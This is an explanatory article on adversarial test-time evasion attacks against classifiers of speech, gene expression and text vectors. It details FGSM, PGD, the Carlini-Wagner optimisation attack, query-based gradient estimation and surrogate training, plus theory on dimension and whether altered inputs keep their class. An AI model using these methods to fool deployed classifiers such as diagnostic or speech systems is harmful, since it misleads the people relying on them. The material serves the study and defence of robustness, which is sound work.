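# Adversarial test-time evasion attacks on speech, gene expression and text feature vectors

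## Classifiers, feature vectors and attacks at test time

A test-time evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong while the correct answer stays the same. In a common example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses to introduce the subject, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had answered "panda" now names another animal. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most of the attacks and defences come from work on images, but many of them need only a list of numbers as input. Engineers also represent speech recordings, measurements of gene activity and written documents this way, which raises the question of whether the same attacks and defences work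 on them.

### Classifiers and decision regions

A classifier is a function $C$ that takes a feature vector $x$, a list of numbers of fixed length, and returns one of $K$ classes. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for example, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so $x$ is a list of 784 grey levels, and the classes are the ten digits. Classifiers often compute a score $F_j(x)$ for every class $j$ and return the class with the highest score, $C(x) = \arg\max_j F_j(x)$. In a deep neural network, many layers of simple nonlinear units compute these scores. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The weights stay fixed after training, including during an evasion attack.

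Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. The classifier divides this space into decision regions, one per class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, describes evasion as an attacker moving a point across the boundary into another region, although people would still agree on its original class. The attack is possible because the boundary a model learns may not lie where people would put it.

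### What the attacker wants and knows

In data poisoning, unlike evasion, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the trained model is faulty. In model reverse engineering, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries to work out its decision rule. Reverse engineering doesn't cause misclassifications by itself, but it can give an attacker the knowledge needed for an evasion attack.

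How much the attacker knows matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. The attacker can still train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting input on the real target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an altered input made against one model to fool another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

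Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, object to the term "black box" because the attacker must still know at least which changes to an object will alter its features. Adding code that never runs, for instance, does not affect a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Attackers already know which changes matter for images, because the features are the pixels, but they may not know this for other kinds of data.

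A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. These terms can confuse readers of the older security literature, where "targeted" means aimed at particular samples or users. Biggio and Roli keep that older meaning and use "specific" and "generic" errors for the distinction between outputs.

Most studies assume that the attacker knows the input's correct label. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) point out in *When Not to Classify* that this depends on where the input comes from. An attacker who supplies the input can pick one with a known label, but an attacker who intercepts someone else's input may not know its label. If the classifier would have misclassified that input, forcing it to change its answer could correct the mistake.

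### Measuring the change

The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$ between the altered vector and the original, and the budget, usually written ε, is the largest size it may have. Size here needs a definition. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- $L_0$ is the number of entries that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
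- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

A toy classifier labels a vector of three numbers A if the second number is larger than the third, and B otherwise, so it labels (3, 5, 2) A. An attacker who changes the vector to (3, 1, 5) gets B, with a perturbation of (0, −4, 3). Two entries differ, so $L_0$ is 2; $L_2$ is $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$; $L_\infty$ is 4. A smaller change also works: (3, 3.5, 3.5) gets B with an $L_\infty$ of 1.5 and an $L_2$ of about 2.1. An attacker who wanted to change as few entries as possible would instead lower only the second number, by 3. Which attack is smallest therefore depends on the measure.

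Researchers usually defend these measures for images by arguing that they roughly track what people can see, although Carlini and Wagner say that none does so perfectly. This argument has no obvious counterpart for a gene expression profile, which nobody perceives directly.

### How sounds, tissue samples and documents become vectors

A feature map is the procedure that turns a real object into a feature vector. For a digital photograph it does very little. For speech, gene expression and text it can involve a series of laboratory steps or a lot of computation, and the system's designer has to choose some of the details.

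A digital recording is a list of readings of a sound wave. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack a speech recogniser using audio with 16,000 readings per second, each a signed 16-bit value (a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767). At that rate, ten seconds of speech is a vector of 160,000 numbers. A network can take these numbers as input directly, but many systems first convert them into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.

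Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, does this in steps that *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) lays out. The software cuts the waveform into frames of 25 milliseconds and starts a new frame every 10, so neighbouring frames overlap. A Fourier transform splits each frame into its frequencies, and squaring the magnitudes gives the power at each one. Then 80 filters add up the power in 80 bands, and a logarithm compresses the totals:

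$$F_n(m) = \log\left(\sum_k H_n(k)\,\left|\mathrm{DFT}\{x_m\}(k)\right|^2\right)$$

Here $x_m$ is frame $m$, $k$ runs over the frequencies, and $H_n(k)$ is the weight that filter $n$ gives to frequency $k$. The filters are evenly spaced on the mel scale, $2595\log_{10}(1 + f/700)$ for a frequency $f$ in hertz, which spaces pitches roughly as people hear them. Thirty seconds of sound becomes a grid of 80 × 3,000 numbers. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) instead uses 40 filters and resizes every spectrogram to 40 × 128. The same sound therefore has many possible feature vectors, and an attacker may alter either the waveform or the features computed from it.

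A gene expression profile has one number per gene, measuring how active that gene is in a sample or cell. Active genes produce messenger RNA, which laboratories measure in two main ways. The older one is the microarray, a solid surface with short single strands of DNA, called probes, at known positions. According to *Review of Molecular Technologies for Investigating Canine Cancer*, technicians label genetic material from the sample with a fluorescent dye and let it bind to the matching probes. A laser then makes the dye glow, a scanner photographs the surface, and software turns the brightness of each spot into a number.

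Those raw numbers need more processing before a classifier can use them. Gao, Yourick and colleagues (2025), in *An updated comparison of microarray and RNA-seq for concentration response transcriptomic study*, used a standard procedure that subtracts background glow, forces all the arrays in a study onto a common distribution of values, merges the probes that belong together and takes logarithms to base 2. Because of the second step, a sample's numbers depend partly on which other samples the software processed with it.

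The newer method, RNA sequencing, reads fragments of the genetic material and counts how many come from each gene. This produces a list of whole numbers, many of them zero, whereas a microarray measures brightness on a continuous scale. Analysts then rescale the counts, because otherwise genes would seem more active in a sample with more fragments read, and often take logarithms. Sequencing has largely displaced microarrays. In *The Role of Microarray in Modern Sequencing*, Raplee, Borkar and colleagues (2025) report that it accounted for 85% of submissions to a major public repository of expression data as of 2023. They also ran both methods on the same blood samples from 35 people. After filtering, the microarray data covered 15,828 genes and the sequencing data 22,323. The median correlation between the two profiles of a sample was 0.76, which is strong, but the two vectors still differed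 noticeably.

The simplest feature map for documents counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs and ignores the order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Such vectors are long, and most of their entries are zero. Latent semantic indexing (LSI) shortens them. It arranges the counts for a whole collection in a matrix $X$, with a row per word and a column per document, and uses singular value decomposition to find the best approximation $X \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$ with only $k$ dimensions, often a few hundred. A new document with counts $d$ then gets the short vector $U_k^\top d$. Each entry of this vector is a weighted sum of all the word counts, so unlike a count, it can be fractional or negative.

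Word embeddings represent each word as a vector. In word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, a small neural network learns these vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts are close together. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) remarks in passing that directions in this space can encode relations and analogies between words, while a single coordinate probably means little by itself. A document can then be represented by the average of its word vectors or by the whole sequence of them. The vectors are continuous, but the vocabulary is finite, and nearly all points in the space correspond to no word. NIST accordingly classes text as a discrete domain and images and audio as continuous ones. Converting an altered vector back into a real document, sound or sample is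 a separate problem.

### From spam filters to the 2019 survey

Evasion attacks began with text. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli stress this history because many later papers date the field from the discovery of adversarial images.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a general method for evading any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. The attacker follows the slope of the score downhill until the malicious sample looks legitimate, staying within a set distance of the starting point. They illustrated the method on handwritten digits, but their main test was on PDF files that carry malware. The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords. They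 allowed the counts only to increase, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but deleting one tends to corrupt the file. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the model did nearly as well with a substitute trained on 100 files. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their scores were so flat in places that there was no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the sample towards typical legitimate files allowed the attack to continue.

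Szegedy and colleagues independently developed a similar method for deep networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they searched for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest $L_2$ norm that would make the network assign $l$ to $x + r$ while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations fitted to the model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. This result drew wide attention, and most of the research that followed was on images.

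In the introduction to their survey, Miller and colleagues write that some attacks and defences are general-purpose and apply "whenever data samples are represented as vectors of continuous-valued features". They suggest that methods for images "may also be applicable" to speech waveforms or features derived from them, to gene microarray profiles, and to documents that LSI, word2vec or a similar technique has turned into continuous vectors. They make this point to explain why they refer to "patterns" rather than images.

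The word "may" is an important qualification, because Miller and colleagues report no experiments on speech, gene expression or text at that point, and their own benchmark tests later in the survey use images. Their condition also concerns only the form of the data. Even if a vector is continuous, an altered version may not correspond to any real sound, sample or document, and the correct answer may have changed.

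They do cite work by others on voice commands and on music. One of the music studies adapted the attack of Szegedy and colleagues to a music genre classifier that judged short overlapping frames. A change to one frame had to agree with the changes to every frame it overlapped, so the attack needed an extra iterative procedure to make the frames consistent. This suggests that moving a method to new data takes some effort. Research on the three kinds of data has also grown unevenly since. NIST's 2025 list of the data most often studied in work on attacks includes audio, text and tables of health records, but not gene expression.

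## Why an attack written for images can run on any continuous vector

The suggestion that image attacks may also work on speech, gene expression and text rests on four premises:

1. The classifier's input is a vector of continuous values in a known range.
2. The attacker can compute or estimate how the model's loss changes with each value. (The loss is the number that training minimises, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low score.)
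3. A change within the budget leaves the true class intact.
4. The altered vector can reach the classifier as a real input.

The first two are about mathematics and software, and the attacks' formulas are enough to check most of what they require. The other two are empirical, because they depend on what people hear, what a laboratory can measure and which sentences exist.

Even images are not strictly continuous, because pixels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Audio readings are whole numbers too. Attackers calculate with fractions and round at the end, which has little effect on the attack when the permitted values are close together. Word counts are much coarser, so rounding removes a change of 0.3 in a count. For such data, Biggio and colleagues suggest moving to the permitted neighbouring point whose direction best matches the slope of the score.

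File formats fix the range of values for pixels and audio, but LSI coordinates and the logarithms of sequencing counts have no such limits, so an attacker has to choose some, such as the lowest and highest values in a dataset. Using a single ε for every entry makes sense only if the entries share a scale. A shift of 0.5 may be trivial for a gene whose activity varies widely but large for one that hardly varies. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation.

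### Three attacks, step by step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per input value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Neural network software already computes gradients with respect to the weights during training. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The attack then goes as follows:

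1. Compute the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the input $x$, its correct label $y$ and the model's weights $\theta$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x J$.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the input.
5. Cut off any value that has left the permitted range.

In one line, before the last step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

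If the gradient is (0.2, −0.01, 3) and ε is 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Every value changes by the full 0.1, even the second, which barely affects the loss, because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each value separately and leaving one unchanged would not let another change more. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.01 + 3) = 0.321. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and steps the other way to reduce it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the cut-off in the last step as a setting in CleverHans, a software library of attacks.

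One large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

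where α is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and Π moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. With an $L_\infty$ budget that only means resetting any value that has drifted more than ε from its original. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, and may repeat the run from several.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that other methods using only gradients would rarely do much better. PGD has since become the standard test of a defence, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes. It can be much stronger than a one-step attack. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) attacked a small network that classified 98.63% of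 MNIST digits correctly. With ε at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, one-step FGSM cut its accuracy to 60.20% and twenty steps of PGD cut it to 32.47%.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss as far as they can. The optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} F_i(x') - F_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

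The first term is the size of the change. The second is positive as long as some other class scores higher than $t$, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by κ, so κ sets the model's target confidence in the wrong answer. The attacker picks a value of $c$, lowers the sum by gradient descent and checks whether the model now classifies the input as $t$. If it does, the attacker tries a smaller $c$, which puts more weight on keeping the change small. Otherwise, the attacker tries a larger $c$. To keep values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write $x' = \tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search over $w$, which can take any value. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the formula is $x' = a + \tfrac{b-a}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$.

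None of these lines refers to pixels. The attacks need a vector, a label, a model with a gradient, a range and a budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another library, likewise states the optimisation attack for "a fixed input x". The image-specific part is the allowed set $S$. Mądry and colleagues define it as a subset of $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of all lists of $d$ numbers, and for images they choose it to capture perceptual similarity. Someone who runs the code on gene expression has to choose a different set, without guidance from the code.

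The gradient may also have to pass through the feature map. This works for a spectrogram because every step from the waveform onwards has a derivative almost everywhere, so an attacker can compute how the loss changes with each sample of the waveform. The laboratory steps that turn tissue into an expression profile have no such derivative, nor does the step from a sentence to its word counts.

### Attacks without the gradient

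An attacker who sees the model's scores but not its weights can estimate the gradient from queries. The simplest way is to query the model with one value raised by a small amount $h$, query it again with that value lowered by $h$, and divide the difference in loss by $2h$. Repeating this for every value takes 200 queries for a 100-dimensional LSI vector, 40,000 for 20,000 genes and 32,000 for one second of audio with 16,000 readings. Twenty steps of PGD on that audio would take 640,000 queries.

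It is cheaper to change all the values at once in random directions. For $q$ random vectors $u_j$, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{J(x + h u_j) - J(x - h u_j)}{2h}\,u_j$$

Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative one, so their weighted average points roughly along the true gradient. Fewer queries give a noisier estimate. If the system returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the output. The attacker can instead start from an input that the system already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

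A surrogate avoids most of these queries. In the procedure Miller and colleagues describe, the attacker collects a few labelled samples, trains a surrogate on them, and shifts every sample by a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The target model labels the shifted samples, and the attacker adds them to the training set and retrains. The set doubles each round, so 100 samples become 6,400 after six rounds. The new points lie closer to the target's boundary each round, which helps the surrogate copy it, but they also look less like ordinary data and so are easier to detect. Miller and colleagues also warn that extracting models with very many inputs may take far more queries than the published demonstrations did, some of which used ten thousand or more. Once the surrogate is good enough, the attacker runs FGSM, PGD or the optimisation attack on it and relies on the resulting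 adversarial examples transferring to the target.

The second premise fails for decision trees. A tree checks one feature at a time against a threshold, such as whether a gene's activity exceeds 7.2. If a sample's value is 6.9, raising it to 6.91 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. The same holds for every other feature, except exactly at a threshold, where the output jumps and has no slope. FGSM then adds ε times zero, and estimating the slope by querying the model with small changes to the input also gives zero. Random forests and other combinations of trees, which are popular for tables of measurements such as expression profiles, have the same problem.

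Trees can still be attacked. In the example, a single change of just over 0.3 takes the gene past its threshold. An attacker who knows the tree can read its thresholds, and one who doesn't can train a neural network on the tree's predictions and attack that network instead. Biggio and colleagues noted that their gradient method doesn't cover decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, but they expected that attackers could use search heuristics against them.

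### How small changes add up

An attack that runs need not succeed with a small budget. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why it often does using the simplest model, a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$. Suppose there are $n$ weights, all of size $m$ but with different signs. Adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting it from every input with a negative weight moves the score by

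$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon n m$$

Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If each input changes independently by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, each change has variance ε²/3. The score changes by zero on average, and because the variances of independent changes add, the standard deviation of the change is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$. The aligned change is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ times as large as a typical effect of noise. The table gives both in units of $\varepsilon m$.

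| Input | Values (n) | Aligned change | Random noise (standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI vector | 100 | 100 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Word embedding | 300 | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 784 | 16 | 48 |
| One second of audio | 16,000 | 16,000 | 73 | 219 |
| Expression profile | 20,000 | 20,000 | 82 | 245 |

This is why a classifier can remain accurate on noisy inputs but fail under an attack of the same size per value, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. It also explains why training on noisy data gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network with ordinary training.

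Real weights differ in size, and the ratio is then $\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, this is about 80% of $\sqrt{3n}$. The ratio is much lower if most weights are zero, because only the values the classifier uses count toward it. A diagnostic test that measures 20,000 genes but puts equal weight on just 50 of them has a ratio of about 12, so it belongs with the LSI vector at the top of the table.

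The same sum helps to explain transferability. Suppose all weights are the same size and the attacker's surrogate matches the signs of only 60% of the target's weights. Then 60% of the changes push the target's score the intended way and 40% push it back, which leaves a fifth of the full effect. For a second of audio, that is still 44 times the effect of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, and they report some supporting evidence. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

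### Margins and curved boundaries

The table compares an attack with noise, but to change the decision an attack has to exceed the margin, the amount by which the correct class is ahead, and margins can also grow with dimension. Suppose each of the $n$ features averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the classifier gives every feature the weight $m$. An average member of the first class then scores $nm\mu$, and the attack subtracts $\varepsilon nm$. The $n$ cancels, so the attack reaches the boundary when ε equals μ, whether the vector has 100 entries or 20,000.

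Dimension matters in this example only because it allows accurate classifiers to rely on weaker features. If each feature also carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, adding up $n$ features partly cancels the noise, and the classifier's accuracy depends on $\mu\sqrt n/\sigma$. A value of 3 makes the classifier right 99.9% of the time. With 100 features this requires μ to be 0.3σ, but with 20,000 features 0.02σ is enough. The second classifier is just as accurate, but an attacker needs to shift each feature by only 0.02σ.

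Extra features make a classifier easier to fool only if they are independent. If every feature is copied ten times, the margin and the attack both grow tenfold, and the classifier is no easier to fool. Neighbouring audio readings are nearly copies of each other, and many genes rise and fall together. A second of sound or a full expression profile therefore has far fewer independent features than its length suggests, so the 219 and 245 in the table are weak evidence of how small a successful attack can be.

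*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related objection, that the ε an attacker needs depends on how far the input lies from the boundary. It also presents a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples under the usual distance measures. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε at 0.25. People could still read the altered digits, although a quarter of the pixel range is not a tiny change.

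Many deep networks are piecewise linear rather than linear, meaning they behave as one linear function within a small region and as another in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured these regions along the line from an input to its FGSM version. The two points lay in different regions, and the line crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. According to the paper, this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

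It does rule out the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function from the input to the altered copy, but the attacks require much less than that. FGSM works if the slope at the starting point is a fairly good guide to which direction raises the loss, and PGD recalculates the slope at every step. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many image networks with different defences and found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even when the attacks took many steps.

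The linear argument does not apply to some models. Radial basis function networks, for example, respond strongly only near particular stored points. One such network misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, so a user could have discarded them. However, Goodfellow and colleagues add that these models generalise poorly, and they failed to train deeper versions well.

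### What the theory says about dimension

Theorists have reached different answers on whether longer inputs make models more vulnerable in general, because some make assumptions about the model and others about the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues hold the average weight $m$ fixed, so the effect of an attack grows in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because engineers set a network's initial weights to shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ to keep the scores from growing too large. The aligned change is then proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, while ordinary scores stay about the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that vulnerability grows as $\sqrt n$ for a wide class of networks, however the layers are arranged. The proof assumes random, independent weights with mean zero, as in a network before training, and it leaves out residual connections,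 the shortcuts between layers that most large networks now have. It does not assume that the inputs are images. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) uses a different method to prove that small adversarial changes exist for convolutional networks of any fixed depth, again with random weights.

Trained weights are not random, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradients still grew as $\sqrt n$ after training, although the copies added no information. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect, and strong enough PGD training removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. In this case the networks themselves caused the extra vulnerability, since a classifier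 that averaged the copies would have been no more vulnerable than before.

Other results hold for every possible classifier and put the burden on the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs with $n$ values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube in $n$ dimensions. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest value of that class's probability density. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within $L_2$ distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

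$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The exponent here follows a correction in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).) The geometric reason is that in high dimensions, nearly all of the cube lies close to the edge of any region that fills half of it. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1, and more than 99% of its members are within a distance of 1 from another label. That distance is very short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 126 for 16,000 values.

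But the formula depends on $U$. If the class fills only half the range of each value, $U$ is $2^n$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about $0.47\sqrt n$, nearly half the diagonal. Shafahi and colleagues accept that real data are concentrated in this way. They prove that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if ε is scaled with the image. They also compared enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels to small colour photographs with 3,072 values. The photographs were far easier to attack, and they conclude that the complexity of the data matters more than the number of values.

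*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the cube with a generator, a smooth function that turns $d$ hidden, normally distributed factors into an image. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the factors, and no class covers more than half of the data, then a change of size $2L$ can alter the label of over 80% of inputs. After suitable scaling, a typical input has a size of about $\sqrt d$, so this change is small when $d$ is large and $L$ is not. The paper also shows that two accurate classifiers must share many of these perturbations. The bound doesn't depend on the number of recorded values, so if a few dozen biological processes drove most of the variation in 20,000 genes, it would depend on those few dozen processes.

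Both results hold for any way of dividing inputs into classes, including the correct one, which is an important limitation for the third premise. The theorems show that a nearby point has a different label, but the true class may also have changed. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if natural images really came from a smooth generator with many factors, small changes would fool people too.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether the assumptions hold for real images. They scaled three image collections to several resolutions and estimated the share of the available space that each class occupied. That share shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, so $U$ was enormous and the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues was below zero. When they attacked 192 networks, however, attacks still got easier as resolution rose. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per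 value needed for a 90% success rate against the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the collection.

The effect is real but smaller than the simplest theories predict. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 if a fixed $L_2$ distance were enough to fool the network at every size, or if vulnerability grew as $\sqrt n$. Targeted attacks needed somewhat larger changes than untargeted ones, and the absolute difference shrank as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Only an explanation based on network design would apply directly to a similar network trained on sound or gene activity.

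All of this also assumes that the attacker can move the input in any direction. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the input the same size and varies the number of dimensions in which the attacker may change it. We can roughly estimate the effect of this restriction with the linear model. If the attacker can move only within a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, the best attack with a given $L_2$ budget keeps about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its effect. An attacker with 200 usable directions among 20,000 genes would keep about a tenth of the full effect.

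## Whether the altered vector keeps its meaning and can be made real

FGSM and PGD return a list of numbers that a model misclassifies. The evasion attack succeeds only if the correct answer is still the original one (premise 3) and the list can reach the classifier as a real input (premise 4). Researchers can usually check both conditions for a photograph by looking at the altered image. Other kinds of data need a different check, and it is sometimes unclear what that check should be.

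### Who decides the correct answer

Researchers use three definitions of a successful attack, which *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares formally. Let $f$ be the classifier and $c$ the function that gives the correct class:

- Prediction change: $f(x') \neq f(x)$, so the output differs from the earlier output.
- Corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$, so the output differs from the correct class of the original.
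- Error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$, so the output differs from the correct class of the altered input.

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions of a successful attack agree if the classifier was right about the original and the alteration doesn't change the correct class. But suppose an attacker redraws a 3 until it is plainly a 5, and the classifier answers "5". The first two definitions count this as a success, although the classifier made no mistake. The error-region definition doesn't, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't measure it, because altered inputs come without labels. Most studies therefore use one of the other two and assume that keeping the alteration within a small budget preserves the class.

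In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. For each digit, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between the two to build a perturbation. They asked several people to label each result and counted a success when more than 70% agreed on a new digit. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 21% of the images changed class. With a budget of 0.4, 37% changed class, or 88% when people made the alterations by hand.

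One published defence came with a proof that it would keep the original, correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was sound, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-altered images, because the model kept its original answer after the digit had changed.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is, in general, as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed members of the same class closer together than members of different classes, anyone could keep one labelled example per class, give each new input the label of the nearest example, and never be wrong. A budget has to work only for small changes to ordinary inputs, which is a weaker requirement, but someone still has to check it against correct labels.

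Miller and colleagues define evasion as a change that makes the classifier disagree with "a consensus human decision". People can make that decision by listening to a recording or reading a document, but they can't make it by reading a list of 20,000 gene expression levels, so the correct label has to come from another source.

If the label is a diagnosis, it is a fact about the patient that a pathologist or the later course of the disease may establish. Editing a data file doesn't change the patient, so even a huge edit preserves the true class. Limiting the size of the edit then matters only for avoiding detection.

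Biologists often work out a cell's type from its gene expression profile. In *adverSCarial*, a software package for attacking cell-type classifiers, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) used a standard dataset of about 2,700 blood cells. They had a program group cells with similar profiles, then named each group by its marker genes, which are active mainly in one type of cell. An attack that alters marker genes could therefore also change the label this procedure would give, making it unclear whether the classifier had made a mistake.

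### Why the same ε means different things

The same change can matter far more in one entry of a vector than in another. In 16-bit audio, a change of 100 is 40 decibels below the peak of a passage that reaches 10,000, but only 6 decibels below the peak of one that reaches 200, where a listener is much more likely to notice it. Loud sounds can also hide quieter ones at nearby pitches, an effect called auditory masking. The threshold of audibility therefore varies within a single recording.

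Dividing each gene's values by their standard deviation puts all genes on one statistical scale, but equal steps on that scale can be very different biological changes. Suppose the values are logarithms to base 2 and ε is half a standard deviation. Increasing a gene with a standard deviation of 0.2 by ε raises its value by 0.1, which means about 7% more messenger RNA. For a gene with a standard deviation of 3, the increase is 1.5, which nearly triples the messenger RNA.

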